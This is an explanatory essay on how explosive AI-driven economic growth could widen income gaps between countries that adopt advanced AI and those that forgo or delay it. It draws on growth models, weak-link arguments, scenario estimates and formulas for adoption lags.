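# How explosive AI-driven growth raises the cost of delaying or forgoing automation

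## Growth rates, income gaps and what it means to decline a technology

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what a country or the world produces. In the richest countries it has been slow and fairly steady for about a century and a half. Some economists and AI researchers think that advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most of the work people now do, could make growth several times faster. Many other economists expect a much smaller effect. If growth did speed up that much, a country that declined or delayed the technology would fall behind those that adopted it, and the gap would widen every year that they grew faster.

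An adopting economy is a country or bloc that deploys advanced AI widely in production and research. A restraining economy is one that chooses to forgo, delay or limit its use of advanced AI. The growth premium is the adopting economy's annual growth rate minus the restraining economy's, in percentage points. If the adopting economy grows at 5 percent a year and the restraining one at 2 percent, the premium is three points.

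### Output, income and compounding

Economists usually measure a country's output by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the final goods and services it produces in a year. Gross world product is the sum of every country's GDP. GDP divided by population is output per head, which also serves as a measure of average income. To compare incomes across countries and centuries, economists convert them into international dollars, a unit that adjusts for inflation and differences in the cost of living. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) reports that average income is below 1,000 international dollars a year in the poorest countries and more than 50 times higher in rich ones.

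Total output equals population times average income, so it can grow because there are more people or because each person produces more. Living standards depend on average income, while a state's power relative to its rivals depends more on total output.

Growth compounds, because each year's percentage applies to an economy that earlier growth has already enlarged. An economy of 100 growing at 2 percent reaches 102 after one year and 104.04 after two. The extra 0.04 looks like nothing, but over decades it comes to dominate. The time an economy takes to double is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where *g* is the growth rate written as a decimal. At 2 percent that is 35 years. At 30 percent it is a little over two and a half. (A common shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage. It works well at low rates and badly at high ones: for 30 percent it gives 2.3 years, which is too short.)

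| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 25 years (start = 1) | Roughly the pace of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 | US income per head since the 1870s |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 | World output since 1900 |
| 9.5% | 7.6 years | 9.7 | China's output, 1979–2018 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 | Explosive growth |

The growth rate in the last row is fifteen times the rate in the first, and the economy ends up about 430 times as large as the one in the first row. People tend to assume that the effect of a higher growth rate is proportional, which at rates like these gives an estimate that is too low by more than a factor of ten.

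### What counts as explosive growth

The 30 percent figure comes from Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defined explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year. World output has grown at about 3 percent a year since 1900, and Davidson asked whether it could grow ten times as fast; the threshold was not derived from a model. Sceptics have accepted the same threshold, including in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, which questions the methods of people who take the prospect seriously.

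Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a plain-language companion piece, illustrates how fast such growth would be. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. At ten times the pace, they would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone, released in 1983, cost about $10,000 and ran for half an hour on a ten-hour charge. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have taken about four years.

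No growth rate in the modern record comes close to the explosive rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth in income per head at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, nearly steady through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Jones suggests that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, and that AI could be the next to do the same. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast that total output would grow that year by 3.1 percent in the world, 2.3 percent in the United States and 7 percent in India, the fastest of the major economies, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). China averaged 9.5 percent for four decades, less than a third of the explosive rate, and that was catch-up growth, the faster growth open to a poorer economy that copies methods already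 developed elsewhere.

Davidson replies that the modern record is short. Davidson estimates in that report that growth of world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so anyone who had ruled out a tenfold increase as unprecedented would have been wrong before. The ancient figures are very uncertain, and a pattern of three steps is weak evidence for a fourth. Davidson did not rely on it too heavily either, and concluded only that explosive growth this century has a probability of more than 10 percent. The companion piece gave a probability of at least 25 percent that growth will slow until the world economy takes about 50 years to double. Those estimates date from 2021, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Explosive growth would still require AI to replace human workers in most jobs, including scientific research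 and running factories.

The definition concerns *world* output, which includes the output of restraining economies. If they made up half of it and grew at 2 percent, the adopting half would have to grow at 58 percent for the total to grow at 30 percent. A large growth premium can therefore do a lot of damage to a restraining country's relative position even while world growth stays far below the explosive threshold.

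### The one precedent

For centuries most economies grew at similarly slow rates. Then the Industrial Revolution sped up growth in a few of them, which pulled away from the rest in what historians call the Great Divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper that also promotes the US administration's AI programme, asks whether AI could start a second one.

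The gap ratio is one economy's income divided by another's. Britain's income per head was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). The 1800 ratio is uncertain because no official statistics cover output in Sub-Saharan Africa before 1950. It rests on estimates for West Africa as a whole and could as easily be 4 or 6. It is consistent with Project Syndicate's *In Search of Convergence*, which puts income in the world's richest country in 1776, probably the Netherlands, at about 4 times that of the poorest countries.

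British income per head had to grow only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali's for the ratio between them to rise from 5 to 25 over some 225 years. Nobody would have noticed that difference in any given year. If one economy grew at 30 percent a year and the other at 2 percent, the same widening would take less than seven years.

The gap between rich and poor countries in general followed a similar course. Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, estimated that between 1870 and 1990 the ratio of incomes in the richest countries to those in the poorest rose about fivefold, while the difference in income between the richest country and all the others grew about tenfold. The two measures can change by different amounts because when two countries both double their incomes, the ratio stays the same but the difference in dollars doubles.

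Pritchett's study ends almost exactly when the trend turned. Marginal Revolution's *Convergence, Big Time* (2018) describes work by Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian showing that poorer countries have on average grown faster than richer ones since about 1990, weakly at first and then strongly. Divergence can therefore reverse, but this turn came well over a century after the gap began to open. The average is also a poor guide to any one country, and Mali is still at 25.

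The Great Divergence is a flawed guide to what happens when a country declines a technology, though, because most of the countries that industrialized late did not choose the delay. A commentary in Asharq Al-Awsat attributes much of the divergence after 1870 to colonialism, and a colony does not set its own industrial policy.

Russia and Austria-Hungary were exceptions. Their landed aristocracies blocked industrial development, and the emperors Nicholas I and Francis I held back the building of railways. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain this with a model in which rulers resist change because they fear losing power. Rulers who face strong political competition have little reason to block change, since they could also be replaced for standing still. The same is true of rulers so entrenched that change cannot threaten them, so it is rulers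 between these extremes who block it. Threats from abroad can make them less willing to, which is relevant when one state restrains itself and a rival does not.

Even these cases are imperfect comparisons for a government that held back AI out of concern for safety. Its motive would differ from that of a landowner protecting an estate, and it might well start from a much better position. A rich country that held back AI would already have engineers, reliable electricity and cheap credit, and it could reverse its decision, whereas Mali in 1850 had no such decision to reverse. The precedent is good evidence that small differences in growth turn into enormous gaps, but much weaker evidence about how long a gap would last if a capable country had created it deliberately.

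### Ways of holding back

"Declining AI" covers several policies with very different price tags.

A country that forgoes advanced AI for good bears the cost indefinitely, and it falls further behind for as long as the growth premium lasts. A country that delays eventually gets the technology, but it may not recover the lost ground. If it only matches the leader's growth from then on, the gap stops widening but stays open. To close the gap, it has to grow faster than the leader for a while, as China did.

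A country could also use AI without developing it. Its firms would buy access to foreign systems and keep most of the gains in production, but part of the profit would go abroad and access would depend on foreign suppliers' willingness to keep selling. Many countries are already close to this position without having chosen it. The Council of Economic Advisers put private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 at more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the whole European Union.

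Finally, a country could ban only some kinds of AI, and the output it lost would depend almost entirely on which kinds. Banning AI in weapons would barely affect civilian output, but banning AI that does scientific research might remove much of the acceleration. This is because explosive growth, in Davidson's account, comes from a research loop in which AI systems produce ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output pays for more AI systems.

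It also matters who else holds back. A pause in AI development can be unilateral, with one economy halting while others continue, or global, with all of them halting. Unless either kind of pause also covers use, existing systems keep working, and firms can go on finding new uses for them for years.

### Three losses that people confuse

Arguments about the cost of restraint often go wrong because the two sides mean different kinds of loss. A country can fall behind a rival (a relative loss), end up poorer than it could have been (a counterfactual loss), or end up poorer than it was before (an absolute loss).

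Two imaginary countries each have an income of $50,000 per head. One adopts advanced AI and grows at 10 percent a year for ten years, reaching about $130,000. The other refuses and grows at 2 percent, reaching about $61,000. Suppose the second country would have adopted AI clumsily and grown at only 6 percent. Its income would then have reached about $90,000.

The refusing country's relative loss is that it now has less than half its rival's income. Its counterfactual loss is smaller, about $29,000 per head, because it could not have reached the rival's $130,000 even if it had accepted the technology. It has suffered no absolute loss, since its people are about $11,000 better off than when they started. A defence ministry would call this outcome a disaster, though many households might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

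If both countries pause and grow at 2 percent, the relative loss disappears, but the counterfactual loss remains for both. If only one country pauses, and some of the adopter's inventions spread to it and lift its growth to 3 percent, its income reaches about $67,000. That is more than it would have had under the global pause, even though its rival now has nearly twice as much. A government that pauses could therefore want other countries to keep automating if it cares about living standards, or to pause too if it cares about rank.

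The losses of the Great Divergence were mostly relative. Coefficient Giving points out that the benefits of industrial technology eventually reached the whole world, though very slowly. Its scenario for AI follows the same pattern. It assumes that growth in the leading economies climbs towards 18 percent a year and that developing countries get the same boost ten years late. After 25 years, average income in developing countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag, though they still gain enormously from AI. The relative and counterfactual losses are equally large in this model only because it assumes that a developing country adopting on time would get the same full boost as the leaders. The counterfactual loss is smaller for countries that would have adopted AI badly.

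Growth in one country does not by itself shrink another's economy. A country that restrains automation would become poorer in absolute terms only if something also reduced its income. The price of its exports could fall relative to the price of its imports (a ratio called the terms of trade), its investors and skilled workers could leave for higher returns abroad, or a much richer neighbour could use its strength to force it to make concessions.

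## How large the growth premium could be

If a restraining economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year, the growth premium would depend almost entirely on how fast an adopting economy could grow. Economists' estimates of the premium differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over a decade. In a standard growth model where machines do all the work, growth settles at 18 percent a year, which would be a premium of 16 points. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Acemoglu's estimate covers AI's effect on a limited set of tasks in the near future, while the model assumes that no task needs a person.

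### Why replacing workers with machines could speed up growth

An economy can use part of this year's output to build more capital, such as machines, buildings and computers. It cannot add workers in the same way, because a child takes about twenty years to become a worker and families have tended to have fewer children as countries grew richer.

A haulage firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh truck. Whole economies are more flexible, but they also face diminishing returns to capital. In a textbook model where capital earns 40 percent of all income, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 32 percent (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32), while depreciation doubles. Eventually all investment goes into replacing what wears out, and growth has to come from more workers or better methods.

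Full automation is a state in which machines can do every task needed for production, including making more machines. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and growth can continue through investment alone. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the formula:

growth rate = investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose machines worth $100 produce $50 of output in a year. If the economy invests 56 percent of that output, it builds $28 worth of new machines. If depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year, is 10 percent, it loses $10 worth of old ones. The stock grows to $118, and output grows by the same 18 percent. The stock grows by 18 percent again the next year.

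### Where the 18 percent comes from

The example uses the numbers of Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task a human brain can.) They did not pick the investment share themselves. They derived it from how much households would want to save, which also gives the growth rate directly:

(0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

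The 0.50 is output per unit of capital and the 0.10 is depreciation, so a machine earns its owner 40 percent a year. The 0.04 is impatience, the extra return people require to consume something next year instead of now. The 2 measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, so a higher number means slower growth. In the simulations, growth settles at 18 percent whether machines take 20 years or 5 to become able to do every task, but it reaches that rate sooner on the faster timetable.

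The result depends heavily on saving. With the same machines and a more ordinary investment share of 25 percent, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.50 − 0.10, or 2.5 percent a year, hardly faster than today. Households might well save much more if machines returned 40 percent. But a country that taxed that return to support displaced workers, or whose citizens preferred to spend it, could grow far more slowly with the same technology.

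Machines could also be more productive than Korinek and Suh assume. Latham-Proença calculates that growth would also be 18 percent if $100 of machines produced $92 a year, with an investment share of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent. Nobody has a credible estimate of how much machines would produce in an economy of robots, data centres, mines and power stations, and Latham-Proença uses 18 percent as a benchmark, not a forecast. For growth in Korinek and Suh's equation to reach the explosive threshold of 30 percent, $100 of machines would have to produce $74 a year. Automated research might raise machines' productivity to that level, or might keep raising it, in which case growth would keep accelerating.

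The Foundation for American Innovation objects that models of this kind depend on a precise assumption. If output rises even slightly less than in proportion to capital, returns diminish and growth from investment eventually stops. Korinek and Suh find the same when they add a fixed supply of minerals that earns a tenth of income. But growth can take a long time to stop. With that tenth included and investment held at 56 percent, the capital stock's growth would slow from 18 percent to about 12 once the stock had grown tenfold, and to about 8 once it had grown a hundredfold, by which time an economy that restrained automation would be very far behind.

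Partial automation would raise growth before full automation arrives. Latham-Proença interpolates between 2 percent growth with today's division of work and 18 percent with full automation. Growth reaches 7.7 percent if machines take on half of the tasks people now do, and 12.1 percent if they take on three quarters. The interpolation is rough, and the model behind it assumes that tasks can substitute for one another fairly easily, the assumption sceptics dispute most.

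### Three routes to explosive growth, and what could block them

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes three ways AI that substitutes for human workers could push growth past 30 percent.

One argument for explosive growth rests on the research loop that Davidson also relies on, in which new ideas raise output and higher output supports more research. New ideas get harder to find, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate as long as a 10 percent increase in machines and AI workers raised output by more than about 6.8 percent without any new ideas.

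Another is the number of AI workers. At 2023 prices, they estimate, the computing hardware to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. Duplicating the US workforce of 165 million would then cost about $2.5 trillion, a small sum next to a US capital stock of $70 trillion. On these figures, an economy could grow at 30 percent a year by investing only a fifth of its output, even with no technological progress. But the estimate of the brain's computing needs is very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times higher, which is still within the range they cite, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Since hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, an error of that size would mean a delay of about eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, which is a large omission for physical work.

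The last route is a one-off jump in the level of output. Even if AI never raised the long-run growth rate, automating most tasks quickly would make growth very high during the transition. In their example, machines do 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost and output rises a hundredfold, which is growth of 58 percent a year if spread over ten years, or 12 percent if spread over forty. The hundredfold figure assumes practically unlimited machine work on the automated tasks, but they estimated that the world's entire stock of computers at the time could simulate at most 100 million workers.

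Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections and judge each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth by itself. Slow automation is among the more serious. If a 10,000-fold rise in output were spread evenly over 80 years, output would grow about 12 percent a year, which is faster than China's growth but not explosive. Robotics is the most likely cause of such a delay, but they doubt that it could last more than 30 or 40 years.

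Land and energy could also run short. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If the economy grew at 30 percent a year and used land no more efficiently than today, they would cover all of it in about sixteen years.

AI might also prove too unreliable to work unsupervised. If people still had to do a quarter of tasks, and other tasks were poor substitutes for those, automation would raise output about eightfold in total. Growth would then be explosive only if the whole gain arrived in less than eight years. Regulation is also on the paper's list of obstacles, and it is the only one that an economy restraining automation would create on purpose.

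Overall, they judge explosive growth this century to be about as likely as not, provided that AI automates nearly everything. The estimate depends heavily on that condition. Growth models are also least reliable under such extensive automation, because nobody has observed an economy in which labour was not scarce.

### Weak links

Weak links are tasks that stay slow or still need people, and so limit total output no matter how fast other tasks become. This idea is also called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates it with a comparison by Jones. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because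 people still have to decide what the computer should calculate.

Suppose an economy has two tasks, designing things and installing them, and spends half its money on each. The two are complements, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard way to write this is output = 1 / (0.5/design + 0.5/installation), with design, installation and output all starting at 1.

| Design | Installation | Total output |
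|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3.99 |

The first tenfold improvement in design nearly doubles output. A further hundredfold improvement adds almost nothing because installation is by then the constraint, and at that point doubling installation doubles output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this logic to the US economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, and in a model like the one above, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. They then suppose that AI does half of all paid work with infinite productivity. That half accounts for a third of GDP, and in their preferred version GDP rises by just under 20 percent.

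That figure is sensitive to the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily tasks can replace one another. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. At 0.5, the same automation raises output by 50 percent, and at 0.75 output more than triples. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, but those measure substitution between capital and labour, which includes firms handing whole tasks over to machines, so they probably overstate how easily tasks can replace one another.

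The calculation also assumes the rest of the economy stays the same, so the people and equipment that AI frees up do nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula lets these workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, and with the same elasticity of 0.3 it gives a gain of about 78 percent instead of just under 20. Neither extreme is realistic, because an accountant can retrain as an electrician, but it takes time and some never will. The smaller number is a better guide to the first few years, and the larger one to the decades after.

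Automation matters even when there are weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had frozen automation in 1950, with machines doing only the tasks they already did, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. (Total factor productivity is the part of output not explained by the quantity of labour and capital.) This is the closest thing to a historical estimate of what an economy loses by forgoing automation. The measurement is shaky because they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when. With a lower elasticity, the estimated loss falls to 57 percent.

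Their forecasts vary widely. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per head in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines in every industry instead improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in its fastest case at 13 percent by 2040, and argues that even this is too low because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then.

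The growth premium depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they could, growth would explode. If instead 5 percent of tasks could never be automated and the other 95 percent became free, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year. The growth premium would vanish, though the adopting economy would keep its higher income.

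Weak links may also make AI more dangerous relative to its benefits. Jones points out that damage to a single link can do great harm, so a misused AI could cause such harm long before AI in general makes the economy much richer. For a government considering restraint, this would mean that the risks come well before most of the income it would give up.

### Estimates for the next few years

Acemoglu reaches his low estimate by multiplying the share of spending that goes on the tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains this method and builds on it. In the paper's mildest scenario, workers earn 60 percent of income and AI can affect 20 percent of their tasks by 2030. People use AI in 20 percent of the cases where they could, and each use cuts the cost by about a quarter, or 0.30 in logarithms.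 Although none of these four fractions is especially small, multiplying them (0.60 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30) gives a total productivity gain of only 0.7 percent.

Estimates of the growth premium depend on the inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices, calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with Acemoglu's less than 0.1. Someone who expects AI to do most office work within ten years could use the same method with much larger inputs, though the method is an approximation that works best for small changes.

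Korinek and colleagues do use larger numbers. Korinek co-authored the 18 percent estimate, and his colleagues here include Jones, the main proponent of weak links. Their paper, which the AI company Anthropic published through its Anthropic Institute in September 2026, compares three scenarios for the United States with a baseline in which AI has no effect and GDP grows at 2 percent.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
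|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks AI can affect, 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Growth premium over no AI (points) | 0.4 | 3.4 | 13.4 |

The paper attaches no probabilities to these "what if" calculations. It also includes a survey of 10,980 US adults from August 2026, in which the median answers about AI's progress and use were close to the substantial scenario. These answers measure public expectations and are weak evidence about growth.

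The extreme scenario requires very fast adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and people used it in a tenth of those cases, or 1.4 percent of all work. Reaching 30 percent by the start of 2030 would be a twentyfold increase in three and a half years.

On the other hand, the model leaves out robotics, so AI changes only office and professional work in it. It also omits some of the feedback by which research could speed up automation. Both omissions make the growth figures too low if progress is fast, and the lack of robotics is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030. The 15.4 percent is growth in a single year in which AI is rapidly taking over office work. Sustaining that rate for long would require machines that could do physical work as well.

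Higher output would not necessarily mean higher pay. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, workers' total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and Suh find a similar pattern under full automation. Wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work, then stagnate while output grows at 18 percent. A country that restrained automation could therefore fall far behind an adopting country in GDP while its typical worker fell behind much less, unless the adopting country shared the gains among its citizens.

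### What the growth figures show so far

US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Some economists see this as an early effect of AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, disputes that in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Productivity growth has risen because hours worked have grown much more slowly than before, while output has grown at about the same pace. During the internet boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year.

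CSIS's explanation is that firms kept more staff than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus shrink. The industries that had kept the most extra workers later slowed the growth of hours the most. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries did so, or which ones saw productivity speed up. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity, which adjusts for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment, rose just 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

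AI investment could lift growth for a while without making the economy more productive, because a new data centre adds to GDP in the year it is built, whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. CSIS also finds little sign of a general investment boom. Capital growth has slowed since 2013–2019, unless the statistics miss a lot of intangible capital such as software and data.

On this evidence, AI's measurable share of the recent productivity gain is close to zero. But the industry figures end in 2024, and CSIS accepts that they could miss large benefits inside individual firms. The US Congressional Budget Office is more optimistic about future growth, and in February 2026 it added an allowance for AI-driven productivity growth to its baseline forecast for the first time.

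American growth is far from explosive. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 2.3 percent for 2026, about a thirteenth of the threshold, and a country that had avoided AI until now would have lost very little output. These figures are much weaker evidence about the next few years. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the modest and extreme scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, with ordinary growth that year in both, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

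## How fast an income gap opens

The size of an income gap depends on the growth premium and on how long it lasts. Suppose an adopting economy and a restraining economy start out equal. The adopter grows at a constant rate *gA* and the restrainer at *gR*, both written as decimals. After one year the adopter is (1 + gA) / (1 + gR) times as large as the restrainer, and each further year multiplies the gap by the same number. After *t* years:

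gap ratio = ((1 + gA) / (1 + gR))^t

At 30 percent against 2 percent, the yearly multiplier is 1.30 / 1.02, or about 1.27. The time that a gap of size *N* takes to open is ln N / ln((1 + gA) / (1 + gR)). For a restraining economy growing at 2 percent, this gives:

| Adopter's annual growth | Years to a 2-fold gap | Years to a 10-fold gap | Gap after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 71 | 236 | 1.3 |
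| 5% | 24 | 79 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 30 | 6.6 |
| 18% | 4.8 | 16 | 38 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 9.5 | 430 |

If the economies start with unequal incomes, the formula multiplies their initial income ratio. A restraining economy that starts twice as rich as the adopter loses its whole lead in the time the table lists for a 2-fold gap.

Faster growth shortens the wait for an income gap most when growth is slow. A 2-fold gap opens 47 years sooner if the adopter grows at 5 percent a year instead of 3, but less than two years sooner if it grows at 30 percent instead of 18. For a government deciding what to do over the next decade, whether AI brings growth of 3 percent or 10 therefore matters much more than whether it brings 18 or 30. After one four-year term, the adopter's income is 1.04 times the non-adopter's at 3 percent growth, 1.8 times at 18 percent and 2.6 times at 30 percent.

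The restraining economy would have to grow much faster to delay the gap substantially. If spillovers from the adopter raised the restraining economy's growth from 2 percent to 5 percent a year, a twofold income gap would open in 3.2 years instead of 2.9, assuming the adopter grows at 30 percent.

### Shares of world output

An economy with a quarter of world output is a third as large as the rest of the world combined. To reach half, it has to triple in size relative to the others. To reach 90 percent it has to become nine times as large as all of them together, which means growing 27-fold relative to them. If everyone else grows at 2 percent, the times are:

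| Adopter's annual growth | Years from 25% to 50% of world output | Years from 25% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 113 | 338 |
| 5% | 38 | 114 |
| 10% | 14.5 | 44 |
| 18% | 7.5 | 23 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 13.6 |

The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output today, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay by Davidson. The essay notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. If one economy grew 30 percent a year and the rest of the world grew 2 percent, its output would increase eightfold relative to the rest of the world in less than nine years.

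World growth would be only 9 percent at the start of such a run and 16 percent when the adopter produced half of world output. Even when the adopter produced 90 percent, world growth would be 27 percent, still below the threshold for explosive growth.

The table assumes that every other country holds back, which is unlikely. In the opposite case, one economy with a quarter of world output holds back while the rest grow at 30 percent a year. Its share falls to 10 percent in four and a half years and to 3 percent in ten, even though its own output grows by about a fifth over the decade.

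### The cost of a fixed delay

A country that delays AI may get the same increase in growth later. The adoption lag is the number of years by which one economy's productive use of a technology trails another's. The lag can come from a deliberate pause or from obstacles such as scarce capital and unreliable power.

Suppose AI raises the leader's growth rate by an amount *B*, and the follower gets the same boost *D* years later. For *D* years the leader grows faster by *B*, and then the gap stops widening. Its final size is:

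gap ratio = e^(B × D)

With a boost of 16 percentage points and a lag of ten years, the follower ends up behind by a factor of e^1.6, or 4.95. With a boost of one point, the factor is only 1.1. (This formula uses continuous growth rates, which compound at every instant. A continuous rate of 18 percent is 19.7 percent in ordinary annual terms, so the result is somewhat larger than the 4.3 that the first formula would give.)

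| Boost to growth | 1 year late | 5 years late | 10 years late | 20 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 points | 1.03 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 8 points | 1.08 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 16 points | 1.2 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 28 points | 1.3 | 4.1 | 16 | 270 |

The income gap depends only on the length of the delay multiplied by the growth boost, so a ten-year delay with a 16-point boost opens the same gap as a 20-year delay with an 8-point boost.

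Latham-Proença shows that the final gap is the same whether the boost arrives at once or builds up gradually. At any moment, the logarithm of the gap equals the total boost the leader has received over the previous *D* years. If the boost takes *T* years to reach full strength, the gap keeps widening until year *T* + *D*. For example, suppose the boost rises linearly to 16 points over 15 years, and the follower is ten years late. The gap is 1.1 after five years, 1.7 after ten, 2.9 after fifteen and 4.3 after twenty, and it levels off at 4.95 after twenty-five.

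Coefficient Giving compares this to two Tour de France cyclists who reach a downhill stretch thirty seconds apart. The time between them stays the same, but the distance grows because both are going faster. Five years in, the gap of 1.1 could be mistaken for an ordinary difference in economic performance, even though most of the widening is still to come.

If the boost to growth is temporary, the gap eventually closes, because the leader slows down first and the follower keeps growing quickly for another *D* years until it has received the whole boost too. This would happen if the sceptics are right that weak links limit the total gain from automation. In the earlier example, where 5 percent of tasks are left to people, automation could raise output only 3.6-fold in total, so a follower's delay could never put it behind by more than a factor of 3.6.

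### Growth that keeps accelerating

The formulas so far assume that the leader's growth rate levels off, but in some models of automated research it keeps rising. In the simplest case, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Its output then follows a hyperbola, 1 / (t* − t), which rises without limit as t approaches the date t*.

A follower on the same curve but *D* years behind reaches its vertical date *D* years later. The gap ratio is therefore 1 + D / (t* − t), which grows without limit as the leader approaches t*.

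| Time left before t* | Leader's growth rate at that moment | Gap, follower 1 year behind | Gap, follower 10 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% a year | 1.1 | 2 |
| 5 years | 20% a year | 1.2 | 3 |
| 1 year | 100% a year | 2 | 11 |
| 1 month | 1,200% a year | 13 | 121 |

With a steady growth premium, a one-year lag costs the same share of income whenever it occurs, but on this curve that share stays small for a long time and then rises to almost all of income near the end.

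Differences in size also matter more under hyperbolic growth. Forethought points out that the larger economy grows faster, so its lead widens even if neither is late, whereas the ratio between two economies growing at the same steady rate stays constant. A leader twice the size of its rival and 20 years from its vertical date would be three times as large after ten years and 21 times as large after 19. This assumes that the two neither trade nor copy each other's methods, and Forethought considers copying the most serious objection.

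Hyperbolas have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to between one and two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 (recounted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It described past population quite well but stopped working when birth rates fell.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a more general reason to doubt vertical growth. Ord models AI capability, not GDP, but the argument applies to any process where each round's result feeds the next. An AI system needs time to design, train and test its successor, which Ord calls the generation time. The usual equations leave this time out because they treat improvement as continuous.

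Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This example goes back to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher.

Suppose that no round can take less than a month. At most 48 rounds then fit into four years, and 48 finite improvements, however large, cannot add up to an infinite one. Vertical growth therefore requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. If the rounds took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would still grow without limit, and the vertical date would never come. If the rounds shortened fast enough, even a fixed improvement in each round would be enough.

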